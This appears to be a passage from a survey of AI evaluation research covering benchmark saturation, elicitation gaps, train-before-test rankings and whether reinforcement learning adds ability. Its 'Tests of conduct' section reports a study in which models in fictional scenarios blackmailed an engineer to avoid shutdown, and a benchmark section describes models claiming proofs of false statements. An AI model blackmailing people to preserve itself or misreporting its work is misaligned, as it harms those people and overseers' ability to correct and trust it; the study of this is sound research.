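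By 2026 the difference had largely disappeared. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues report in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) that models now do well on olympiad problems that require proofs. They have retired all their competition benchmarks, including USAMO 2026, partly because scores had come too close to the maximum to be useful. The tournament suggests that more attempts and self-checking at test time explain part of the change. Better training on proofs probably explains another part, but that training first needed better automatic graders. In spring 2025, two of the three models that Petrov and colleagues tried as graders consistently gave far too many points, in one case about 22 times as many as the human graders. Training with such a grader would have rewarded flawed proofs. The models also became better at mathematics in general, and the public evidence doesn't separate these causes.

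### Research mathematics in late 2026

New differences have appeared on harder material. Dekoninck and colleagues run three benchmarks built from recent research papers. In ArXivMath, the model must give a final answer. In BrokenArXiv, it is asked to prove a claim that is in fact false. In ArXivLean, it must write a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The table shows scores in percent on the September 2026 editions.

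| Model | ArXivMath | BrokenArXiv | ArXivLean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 91.5 | 82.7 | 35.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 82.1 | 76.7 | 47.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 87.7 | 49.7 | 39.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open model) | 64.2 | 63.5 | 17.0 |

Gemini 4 Argon beat Opus 5.5 by almost 6 points on ArXivMath but trailed it by 27 on BrokenArXiv, which asks models to prove false claims. A BrokenArXiv response gets no points for claiming a proof, one for repairing the claim without saying so, two for saying that it has no complete proof and three for stating that the claim is false. A model that always said it had no complete proof would score 66.7%. Gemini could certainly have written that, so at least 17 points of its shortfall come from how it responded rather than from a lack of ability.

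A model that always gave up would be useless in practice. The valuable skill, which a model may lack, is recognizing when its own proof has failed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to be good at this. In 168 responses to the August edition, it never claimed a false proof, and in 77 it identified the claim as false.

A small training experiment suggests this behavior is relatively easy to change. Dekoninck and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a very small open model, on a larger model's answers to almost 6,000 questions of both kinds. Its score rose by 2.8 points on ArXivMath and by 10.6 points on a version of BrokenArXiv where the model only has to judge whether a statement is true or false.

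### The chess puzzle of 2023 and 2024

Newer models can also be worse than older ones at a task that both have learned. In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which followed instructions but continued a passage of text instead of conversing as ChatGPT does. *Debunking the Chessboard* traces the excitement about its chess to a widely shared post by Grant Slatton, who estimated that it played at around 1800 Elo, the level of a strong club player. Slatton had earlier reported that GPT-4 in ChatGPT could not really play. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, ran his own experiments that week and noted that until then, good chess programs had to be designed for games.

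A year later, a blogger who writes as Dynomight ran a broader comparison. Thirteen language models, from a small Llama to recent chat models, received the same kind of query and played against the chess engine Stockfish on an easy setting. Only GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did well, as Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) recounts. Dynomight considered four explanations:

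- Large base models can play chess, and post-training for chat destroys the skill.
- OpenAI trained GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games.
- Some model architectures suit chess better than others.
- Different kinds of training data compete, so a model needs a large enough share of chess.

The follow-up a week later weakened the first explanation. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, summarizes Dynomight's revised view that the chat format itself causes much of the poor play. A completion model given a list of moves in standard notation continues it like the text of a recorded game, whereas a chat model receives the list inside a conversation and has to write a reply. With heavy prompt engineering, Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. One technique was to have the model repeat all the moves so far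 before choosing its own, which made the task more like continuing a game record.

For GPT-4o, most of the difference was an elicitation gap. That conclusion does not extend to the small open models, which may never have learned to play chess well. Training data probably matters too, since OpenAI researchers have written that GPT-4's data included games by players rated 1800 or higher. The cleanest test would compare the base and chat versions of one strong model in both formats, but OpenAI did not offer the base versions of these models to the public.

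### How the effect of post-training varies by task

Chess results suggest that a base model can score higher than its post-trained version on one task and much lower on another. Three studies from 2026 measured such differences more systematically.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 7,000 models, most of them open. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that the best 2% of post-trained models reach, given the amount of computation used to pretrain the underlying base model. If C is the number of arithmetic operations in pretraining and z is its base-10 logarithm, their curve has the form

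q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

The score starts near y₀ for small models, rises with computation and levels off at y₀ + L. The curve is a rough, observed ceiling on scores with current post-training methods. At 10²⁴ operations, this ceiling is 83% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, 56% on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, and 54% on the hardest level of MATH.

Base models already score close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but far below it on IFEval and hard MATH problems. Judging base models by their knowledge scores would therefore give a fair idea of their post-trained versions' knowledge but badly underestimate their mathematics. At the same amount of pretraining, the curve for mathematics also kept rising over time, while the curves for knowledge and three other benchmarks stayed nearly flat. Part of the gap in mathematics may come from new learning rather than elicitation, because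 post-training often includes a lot of mathematics. The comparison is also between groups of models, and the best 2% include some that developers tuned with these benchmarks in mind.

The second study found the reverse order. In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) tested models on grammar in 101 languages, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The points system acts as a guide" and the same sentence with "act". In the direct test, the model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence. In the question test, it must answer 1 or 2 to identify the correct sentence. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of the largest model tested in each of four open families. Random guessing would score 50%.

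| Model | Base, direct | Base, question | Post-trained, direct | Post-trained, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.9 | 54.5 | 79.2 | 57.3 |
| TinyAya 3.35B | 76.7 | 55.0 | 74.6 | 54.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.2 | 73.2 | 79.5 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.6 | 84.4 | 76.1 | 82.3 |

Llama's probabilities usually distinguish good grammar from bad, but its answers when asked about the grammar are little better than guesses. Both tests use the same sentences, so this 22-point difference is an elicitation gap, which Chen and Jumelet call the "inarticulate gap". Post-training did not create it, because the base model has an even larger one. The gap is smaller in larger Gemma 3 models, falling from 23 points in the 1B model to 4 in the 27B model for the seven languages with the most text on the web.

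Gemma 4 shows the opposite pattern, scoring higher on the question than on the direct test after post-training. Chen and Jumelet count its 9.5-point fall on the direct test as lost grammatical competence. Some of that fall may come from the test format instead, since accuracy on the question fell by only 2 points. In the direct test, post-trained models receive a bare sentence in a chat format, which is unusual in a conversation. When the researchers put a short English introduction before the sentence, Gemma 4's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 79.8%.

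For languages with little text on the web, the models mostly lack the knowledge. Even the base models scored only 62% to 69% on the direct test in the 36 languages with the least text, compared with 97% to 99% in the seven with the most. An introduction in the language helped somewhat, so elicitation accounted for a small part of the shortfall.

The third study, *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026), tested explanations instead of judgments. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote 236 open questions with ideal answers, and experts graded the responses of 17 models. DeepSeek V3 scored 2.7% as a base model and 40.5% after post-training. The 14B version of Ministral 3 went from 2.5% to 34.9%. On the direct grammar test, by contrast, base models scored on average 3.5 points higher than their post-trained versions. Scores near 3% surely understate the base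 models' knowledge of language. These models received open questions without examples, and their prompts and output limits differed from those of the post-trained models.

Even a post-trained model can lose points by failing to give an answer. In a second round with reworded questions and an AI grader, the reasoning version of Ministral scored 19.3% and the ordinary version 27.9%, but the reasoning version gave no readable answer in over a third of its attempts. Without those attempts, it scored 29.8% on the questions it had answered at least once, slightly ahead of the ordinary version's 28.3%.

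Scores also varied by type of question. Human graders' scores, averaged over all 17 models, were 48.1% for propositional logic, 35.1% for literary analysis, 31.3% for word meaning and 25.4% for questions with misleading premises or distorted wording. All 17 models scored zero on explaining what changes when Hamlet's soliloquy is rewritten in the style of a chatbot. Foster and colleagues infer that post-training adds linguistic skills piecemeal, without adding a general ability to analyze language.

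The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because some categories may contain harder questions. Some of the low scores could also reflect an elicitation gap. On literary questions, the AI grader gave an average of 84% for relevance but only 28% for covering the points in the ideal answer. The models never saw the grading rules, and some might have made more of the expected points if the prompt had explained how complete an answer should be.

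### Tests of conduct

Tests of conduct measure what a model chooses to do, and good behavior on one can also fail to carry over to another. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used a set of fictional scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal can reach it by unethical means. In one, the AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4, a leading Anthropic model from 2025, chose the harmful action in 22% of runs.

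The researchers think the main cause was that safety training for that generation consisted mostly of conversations, while the scenarios gave the model tools and let it act on its own. The scenarios required similar ethical judgment, but in an unfamiliar format. In one experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions to the safety training conversations and varied the instructions more. The model's behavior in the scenarios then improved faster, even though it never needed the tools in those conversations.

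They also compared several sets of example responses for fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4.

| Added training data | Approximate size | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with the harmful option not taken | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasons for the choice | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of scenarios with ethical reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
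| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | 1% |

To get responses with ethical reasons, the team gave the model extra instructions while it wrote the examples and removed those instructions before training. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only has to help, so these conversations look much less like the test. The advice data achieved the same result as the largest set of scenarios and was about one twenty-eighth the size.

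The two approaches looked equally safe on the test scenarios, but their results differed on a separate set of automated audits, which cover a wider range of misbehavior. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehavior on the audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall result.

Besides being unlike the test, the advice data had the advantage that Claude rewrote every response in it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without this last step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, so the quality of the examples mattered at least as much as their subject.

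Anthropic had already seen the same pattern in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training included scenarios similar to the test, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on the scenarios.

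## How much of a model's lead comes from preparation for the test?

Among open models from 2021 to mid-2024, newer models beat older ones on two well-known benchmarks even with the same amount of pretraining computation. This lead vanished once every model had the same task-specific training, so nearly all of it came from better preparation for the tests. A follow-up with more benchmarks found that this training also makes different benchmarks rank models much more similarly. Both studies come from a group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, and neither included any leading closed models.

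### Newer and older models at equal compute

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test in deciding how to train a model. Unlike contamination, it doesn't require the test's own questions to be in the training data. A developer may add question-and-answer examples to the pretraining data, rewrite existing text to look more like a quiz, or try several mixtures of data and keep the one with the best benchmark scores. Developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports in late 2023. For example, Qwen 1.5's pretraining data included instructions with answers, and Google and Meta used benchmark results to choose the data for Gemma and Llama 3. The researchers consider these practices acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

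To measure its effect, they divided 56 base models into those trained before and after November 2023. The models ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, so the team first estimated how much computation went into pretraining each one:

F ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

F is the number of arithmetic operations. Llama 2 70B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, comes to 8.4 × 10²³. Llama 3 8B has about a ninth as many parameters but trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²³, so the two count as nearly equal. The team then fitted this curve to the scores:

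score = r + α × max(0, log F − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from random guessing, c marks the amount of compute at which models start to beat guessing, and α is how quickly scores rise after that. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute. That lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

Next, the team gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections. Afterwards, newer and older models differed by only half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. Newer models had gained little from the training, while older ones often started at the level of guessing and gained 10 points or more.

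If we treat a model's score after this training as its ceiling, newer and older models had nearly equal ceilings at equal compute. The older models' elicitation gap on GSM8K was about 19 points larger, which accounted for the newer models' entire lead.

The finding held when the team moved the dividing date to September 2023 or January 2024, and when it searched for the best training settings for the newer models only. It also held for 36 chat and instruction-tuned models, where the difference fell from 6.3 to 0.1 points on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K. Post-training alone had not removed the difference, probably because developers of early chat models such as Llama 2 Chat aimed to please users and paid little attention to benchmarks.

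The extra training also changed comparisons between model families. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and every Pythia model scored no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same curve.

The extra training could have made the models equal by teaching the older ones what they lacked, which is a serious possibility for GSM8K. Each model went through about 200 million tokens of mathematics problems three times, enough to teach some mathematics as well as the style of the answers. The GSM8K result therefore shows that a little training could reproduce the newer models' advantage, but not that the older models could already solve the problems. After the training, however, models with more pretraining still scored higher, and on MMLU the fitted curve matched the scores more closely than before.

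### The same questions in another format

An experiment that needs no extra training gives better evidence for MMLU. MMLU lists four options and asks for the letter of the right one. In a "cloze" test, the model sees only the question, and the evaluator checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran both versions of MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to the ARC puzzles discussed earlier), and HellaSwag (a test of common sense). The table gives the size of the average difference, in points, between newer and older models at equal compute.

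| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Only the differences in the middle column were statistically significant, and all of them favored the newer models. The newer models knew no more than the older ones but were much better at answering with a letter. Contamination can't easily explain this, because a model that had memorized the answers should have done better in both formats. For ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the training questions used for the last column were the ones collected for MMLU, so practice with the format was enough to remove the significant differences even when the practice questions came from elsewhere.

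The team also tried to create the lead artificially. It trained copies of the larger old models for one pass through the extra training data and compared them with the originals. The trained copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. Further training for both groups reduced the difference to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

Equal training explained less of the newer models' lead on harder benchmarks. The lead fell from 1.4 points to 0.2 on GPQA, but only from 3.6 to 2.4 on MMLU-Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest level of MATH. Part of the remaining lead may still come from preparation. MMLU-Pro offers ten options per question, while the extra training mostly used four, so the models had little practice answering with letters after D. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining lead was 1.6 points and no longer statistically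 significant. For MATH, they suggest that the training problems contained too little mathematical notation, but they didn't test this, and the newer models may really have been a little better.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, without gradual improvement that would have made it predictable. Performance on MMLU seemed to be an example. Older models scored about 25%, the same as guessing, until pretraining reached around 10²² operations, roughly the amount used for Pythia 6.9B. Above that, scores rose quickly.

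Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the older models repeatedly during the extra training and found that scores began to climb at smaller and smaller amounts of compute. After 64,000 practice questions, the climb began at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, the level of Pythia 410M, which took about 6% as much compute to train as Pythia 6.9B. A straight line relating scores to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before the extra training and 95% after it. The small models had evidently learned some of the facts in MMLU but couldn't show it in the required format.

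An earlier explanation attributed emergence to the scoring. Accuracy gives no credit to a model that almost chose the right answer, so it can hide steady progress until that progress crosses a threshold. The team checked this with the Brier score, which accounts for how much probability the model puts on each option, and the sudden rise on MMLU remained. But in the cloze format, even accuracy rose smoothly.

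A claim that an ability emerges at a certain model size therefore applies only to models with a particular amount of preparation. Developers can also better predict how a large model will do by giving small models some task-specific training. The argument is weaker for GSM8K. The ability emerged in much smaller models there too, but after they were trained on up to 320,000 mathematics problems, which may have taught them something new.

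### Sixty-one models on 24 benchmarks

If uneven preparation distorts scores, different benchmarks should rank the same models differently, because each model will be well prepared for some benchmarks and badly prepared for others. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested whether preparing every model equally, a method they call train-before-test, makes the rankings more similar.

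The team used 61 open models from six families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi), including both base and instruction-tuned versions. Of the benchmarks they considered, 37 had the required minimum of 1,000 training questions. They dropped seven that required models to write out answers, mainly because these were slow to run and too hard for small models. They also dropped five on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with training, and one whose ranking of the models ran opposite to almost all the others. The remaining 24 covered language understanding, common sense, general questions, science, mathematics and medicine.

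For each model and each benchmark, the procedure was as follows:

1. Test the model as released. This is the direct evaluation.
2. Fine-tune a copy on the benchmark's own training questions, up to 50,000 of them, for five passes. Repeat this with three learning rates, which control how much each step changes the model.
3. Keep the version that scores best on a separate set of validation questions.
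4. Give that version the benchmark's test questions.

This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. To save memory, the team kept the original weights fixed and trained small sets of added weights. For instruction-tuned models, the team tried training with and without the chat format and kept whichever worked better.

The team then ranked the models on each benchmark and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau (τ), a measure of how often two rankings agree. Suppose one benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D from best to worst, and another ranks them A, C, D, B. Four models form six pairs. The two benchmarks agree on A–B, A–C, A–D and C–D, but disagree on B–C and B–D. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs:

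τ = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings is (1 + τ) / 2, which here is 67%.

| Benchmarks compared | τ, direct | Pairs in same order | τ, after training | Pairs in same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 276 pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 76% | 0.76 | 88% |
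| Nine tests of language understanding | 0.54 | 77% | 0.75 | 88% |
| GSM8K and MathQA | 0.55 | 78% | 0.84 | 92% |
| NQ-Open and the other 23 | 0.23 | 62% | 0.74 | 87% |

The 61 models form 1,830 pairs. Under direct evaluation, two benchmarks typically ordered about 440 of these pairs differently. After training, the number fell to about 220. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

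The mathematics result rests on a single pair of benchmarks. Both contain word problems, but in direct evaluation they ranked models barely more alike than two benchmarks picked at random. The biggest change came on NQ-Open, a benchmark of factual questions with short answers and no listed options. In direct evaluation, its ranking was almost unrelated to that of GSM8K, with a τ of 0.06, and training raised this to 0.62.

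When the team put five worked examples in the prompt, without any training, average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.61, more than a third of the way to 0.76. Random error explains little of the original disagreement. When the team counted two models as tied unless their scores differed significantly, a related version of tau still rose from 0.58 to 0.77.

The choice of benchmarks probably makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the team removed five on which fine-tuning often failed. But the team also removed the benchmark with the most unusual ranking under direct evaluation, which made direct evaluation look better.

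### Perplexity and the main factor

Fine-tuning might produce agreement by itself, for example if all the benchmarks ended up measuring how well a model responds to this kind of training. To check, Zhang and colleagues compared the benchmarks with a measure that involves no questions at all. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. If p₁ to p_T are the probabilities it gave to the T tokens that actually came next, then

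perplexity = 2^(−(log₂ p₁ + … + log₂ p_T) / T)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. Because models divide text into tokens differently, the team used a version calculated per byte of text. They tested the models on Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and research paper abstracts, all from 2025 and so newer than any of the models.

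In direct evaluation, the models' perplexity rankings agreed only moderately with their benchmark rankings, with an average τ of 0.48 (74% of model pairs in the same order). Fine-tuning the models for both kinds of test raised the average to 0.74 (87% of pairs). For base models, perplexity before fine-tuning also predicted benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with a τ of 0.78. The researchers conclude that the agreement reflects something already present in the models. For instruction-tuned models, the same comparison gave a τ of only 0.51, because instruction tuning tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

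The team also asked how many separate abilities the scores seem to reflect. It calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of a model's 24 benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. If every benchmark spaced the models out in the same way, this single number would account for all of the variation. It accounted for 70% in direct evaluation and 86% after training, or 93% among Qwen models alone.

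Much of the other 30% disappeared when all models had the same preparation, so differences in training data probably caused it. From the direct scores alone, it could have looked like a sign that models specialize. In a later blog post, *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang still calls the exact causes an open question.

### How much of the agreement is due to size

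After training, the first principal component rose with pretraining compute. This is unsurprising because the models in the study ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a measure can order such a group fairly well just by separating large models from small ones. The size range also weakens the perplexity argument, since larger models usually predict text better and also learn more from fine-tuning.

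Agreement between benchmark rankings was much lower among models of similar size. For models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, train-before-test raised the average τ from 0.19 to 0.28, so the order of 36% of model pairs still differed between two benchmarks, on average. For models with 9 to 10 billion parameters, τ rose from 0.15 to 0.43. For the Yi models, which had all received similar amounts of pretraining, it rose only from 0.25 to 0.30.

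Zhang and colleagues reply that weak agreement between benchmarks is expected among models of similar size, because size is the main difference between models. Agreement also improved in every size group. But buyers and developers often choose among models of about the same size, and for those models the ranking on one benchmark still only weakly predicts the ranking on another. Differences that persist after equal training may be real strengths and weaknesses, or they may come from random error and incomplete training. The study also did not test whether one main factor would dominate the scores of frontier models, which are far larger and have had much more post-training.

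### Equal training and equally effective training

Train-before-test trains every model on the same questions, but some models may benefit more than others. In the first study, fine-tuning at the usual learning rate lowered the benchmark scores of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and several other models, so the team used a lower rate for them. Chen and colleagues also lowered a model's MATH score by fine-tuning it on MATH's own training set. Bad training can therefore leave a model further below the best score it could reach than it was when released. Trying three learning rates for every model, as in the second study, partly solves this problem.

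The choice of training data also affects scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public collections of worked solutions. Its score on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. An evaluator who picks one collection may therefore favor models that happen to suit it. Wang and Heckel propose preparing models with reinforcement learning on the test questions instead, which requires only one question with a known answer.

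The amount of training can decide which model scores higher. *No Second Run* (2026) describes how quickly a base model learns by its slope, the number of points it gains each time the fine-tuning data grows tenfold. In an invented example, model A scores 50 after 1,000 examples and has a slope of 5, while model B scores 44 and has a slope of 9. A still leads 55 to 53 after 10,000 examples, but B leads 62 to 60 after 100,000. *No Second Run* reports that such overtaking does happen. Any claim about a model's potential, like one about its ceiling, should therefore state the training budget.

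Fine-tuning can also hide real differences between very small models. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) compares models with 16 million parameters that were pretrained in different ways. Their perplexities differed clearly, but after full fine-tuning, their scores on a set of language tests no longer reflected those differences. Equal scores after fine-tuning may therefore mean that the models were equally good beforehand, or that fine-tuning made up for what one of them lacked.

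### Soft-prompt tuning

A much lighter kind of training avoids some of these problems. In *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, Erkan leaves the model unchanged and trains only a soft prompt, which consists of 10 lists of numbers placed in front of each question. These lists replace written instructions but don't have to correspond to actual words. Training takes 80 steps, or about a minute and a half for a model with 7 billion parameters.

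This small amount of training can teach a model to write "#### Berlin" instead of "It is Berlin", but it can teach hardly any geography. Erkan checked this by scoring format and content separately. The share of answers in the right format rose to 90–100%, while the share with the right content stayed flat. Erkan also found that base models with soft prompts ranked in nearly the same order as their post-trained versions.

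A gain from soft-prompt tuning is thus better evidence of an elicitation gap than a gain from training on 600,000 mathematics problems. But soft-prompt tuning probably reveals less of the gap than that training does, because a model may also need practice in choosing a strategy or working through a long problem. It also requires sample questions and access to the model's internals.

### Written answers, agents and closed models

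Twenty-two of the 24 benchmarks in the second study compared the probabilities of given answers, usually in multiple-choice questions. Most people use language models to write, program or carry out tasks, and there is little evidence on how well potential carries over to such work. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) finds only a weak correlation between base models' scores on widely used knowledge benchmarks and their results, after instruction tuning, on HealthBench, which grades open-ended answers about health. This is another reason to distrust direct scores of base models, but it doesn't show that train-before-test would have predicted the results better.

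*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) reports more stable rankings on programming. It compared four base models on SWE-bench Verified, first in a version designed for base models and then as agents after identical fine-tuning on 70,000 examples. The models ranked in the same order both times. This is encouraging, but four models can be ordered in only 24 ways, so the rankings would match by chance about 4% of the time.

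Closed models are a more basic obstacle because many companies don't let outsiders fine-tune their best models. Zhang and colleagues reply that the provider is at fault in such cases, and that this kind of evaluation gives companies a reason to make fine-tuning easier. That doesn't help an evaluator who has to compare those models today. Many newer benchmarks also lack training questions, and the researchers recommend that future ones include them.

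In the first study, fine-tuning the models took about 10,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 400 hours for running the tests. The researchers argue that evaluators could offset the extra computing time by using fewer benchmarks, since the ranking on each one would better predict the rankings on the others. This works for models of very different sizes, but less well for models of similar size, whose rankings still differ between benchmarks after fine-tuning.

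### Potential and the score as released

Zhang and colleagues recommend using train-before-test alongside direct evaluation, because direct scores still matter to people who use a model without training it further. They intend the method mainly for developers who are choosing a base model or deciding which version of an unfinished model to continue training. They liken the winners on ordinary leaderboards to "the weaker student who crammed for the test", and their own leaderboard, LM-Harmony, ranks models by potential instead.

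Users could instead look for a benchmark that closely matches their work and ignore the rest. Zhang and colleagues object that no benchmark matches an application exactly, and that even benchmarks for the same skill rank models inconsistently. They add that many organizations adapt a model before using it, so its potential matters to them too.

Even if a 19-point lead on GSM8K comes entirely from preparation, someone who uses the model without adapting it still gets that advantage on similar questions. The lead is a less reliable guide to performance on other mathematics. Before the models received equal training, 22% of model pairs ranked in opposite orders on GSM8K and MathQA.

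## Does reinforcement learning add ability or bring out what the model already had?

In small open models, reinforcement learning mostly increases how often a model gives correct answers that its base version already gave some of the time. A few experiments also point to new ability, but none settles the question for leading models, whose training is much larger and more varied. If reinforcement learning only brings out existing ability, a base model's low score missed much of what the model could do, whereas the score may have been a fair measure at the time if the training adds ability.

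If the base model already had the ability, it should match the trained model when given enough attempts, and a better prompt or a tiny amount of training should recover much of the gain from reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning adds ability, the trained model should solve problems that the base model never solves in any practical number of attempts, and the gains should depend on accurate rewards.

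### Counting many attempts

The usual measure for this comparison is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | pass@64 | pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 47% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 64% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 10% |

A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts looks weak on a test that allows one attempt, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 64. In an invented example, a base model solves each of 100 problems 10% of the time, while its trained version always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. The trained model leads by 60 to about 10 with one attempt per problem, but the base model leads by almost 100 to 60 with 64 attempts.

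Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually generate a larger number n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate how often a random selection of k would include a success:

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k from the n − c wrong attempts) / (ways to choose k from all n)

If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three attempts contain only wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

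### Base models with more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Results were similar on programming problems and problems with images, although the starting models in those tests had already been instruction-tuned.

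The team also tracked Qwen2.5-7B through GRPO training on 2,000 olympiad-level math problems from Omni-MATH. The table gives its scores in percent on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
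| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training almost tripled the model's chance of solving a new Omni-MATH problem on the first attempt, but the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell by 5 points. On the 2,000 training problems, pass@1 rose from 9.9% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%, so even training directly on these problems did not help the model solve more of them within 256 attempts.

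One likely reason is that training makes rewarded approaches more common and others rarer, including some that would have worked on a hard problem. Yue and colleagues tested this by making the trained model choose its tokens more randomly until its answers were about as varied as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still did better at large k, so the loss of variety explains only part of the decline.

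A model can also reach a correct final answer by luck. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@1024 of about 64%. To check for this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it got right, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These checks make luck an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern, but they are not fully reliable. One of two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct reaches the right answer, 73, only because two arithmetic errors of 100 cancel out.

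The base models were also at a disadvantage because they received no worked examples and often gave answers in the wrong format. Poor formatting therefore explains some of their low pass@1 scores, and a model given many attempts can still produce a correctly formatted answer.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, had a different effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained to imitate solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, clearly beat its base model at every k. The solutions came from outside the base model, so they could contain methods it would rarely or never have produced.

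### Rewards that ignore the right answer

If training mostly brings out existing behavior, it might work even when the rewards contain no useful information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used five kinds of reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
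| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. In Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, however, random and wrong rewards usually had little effect or lowered the score.

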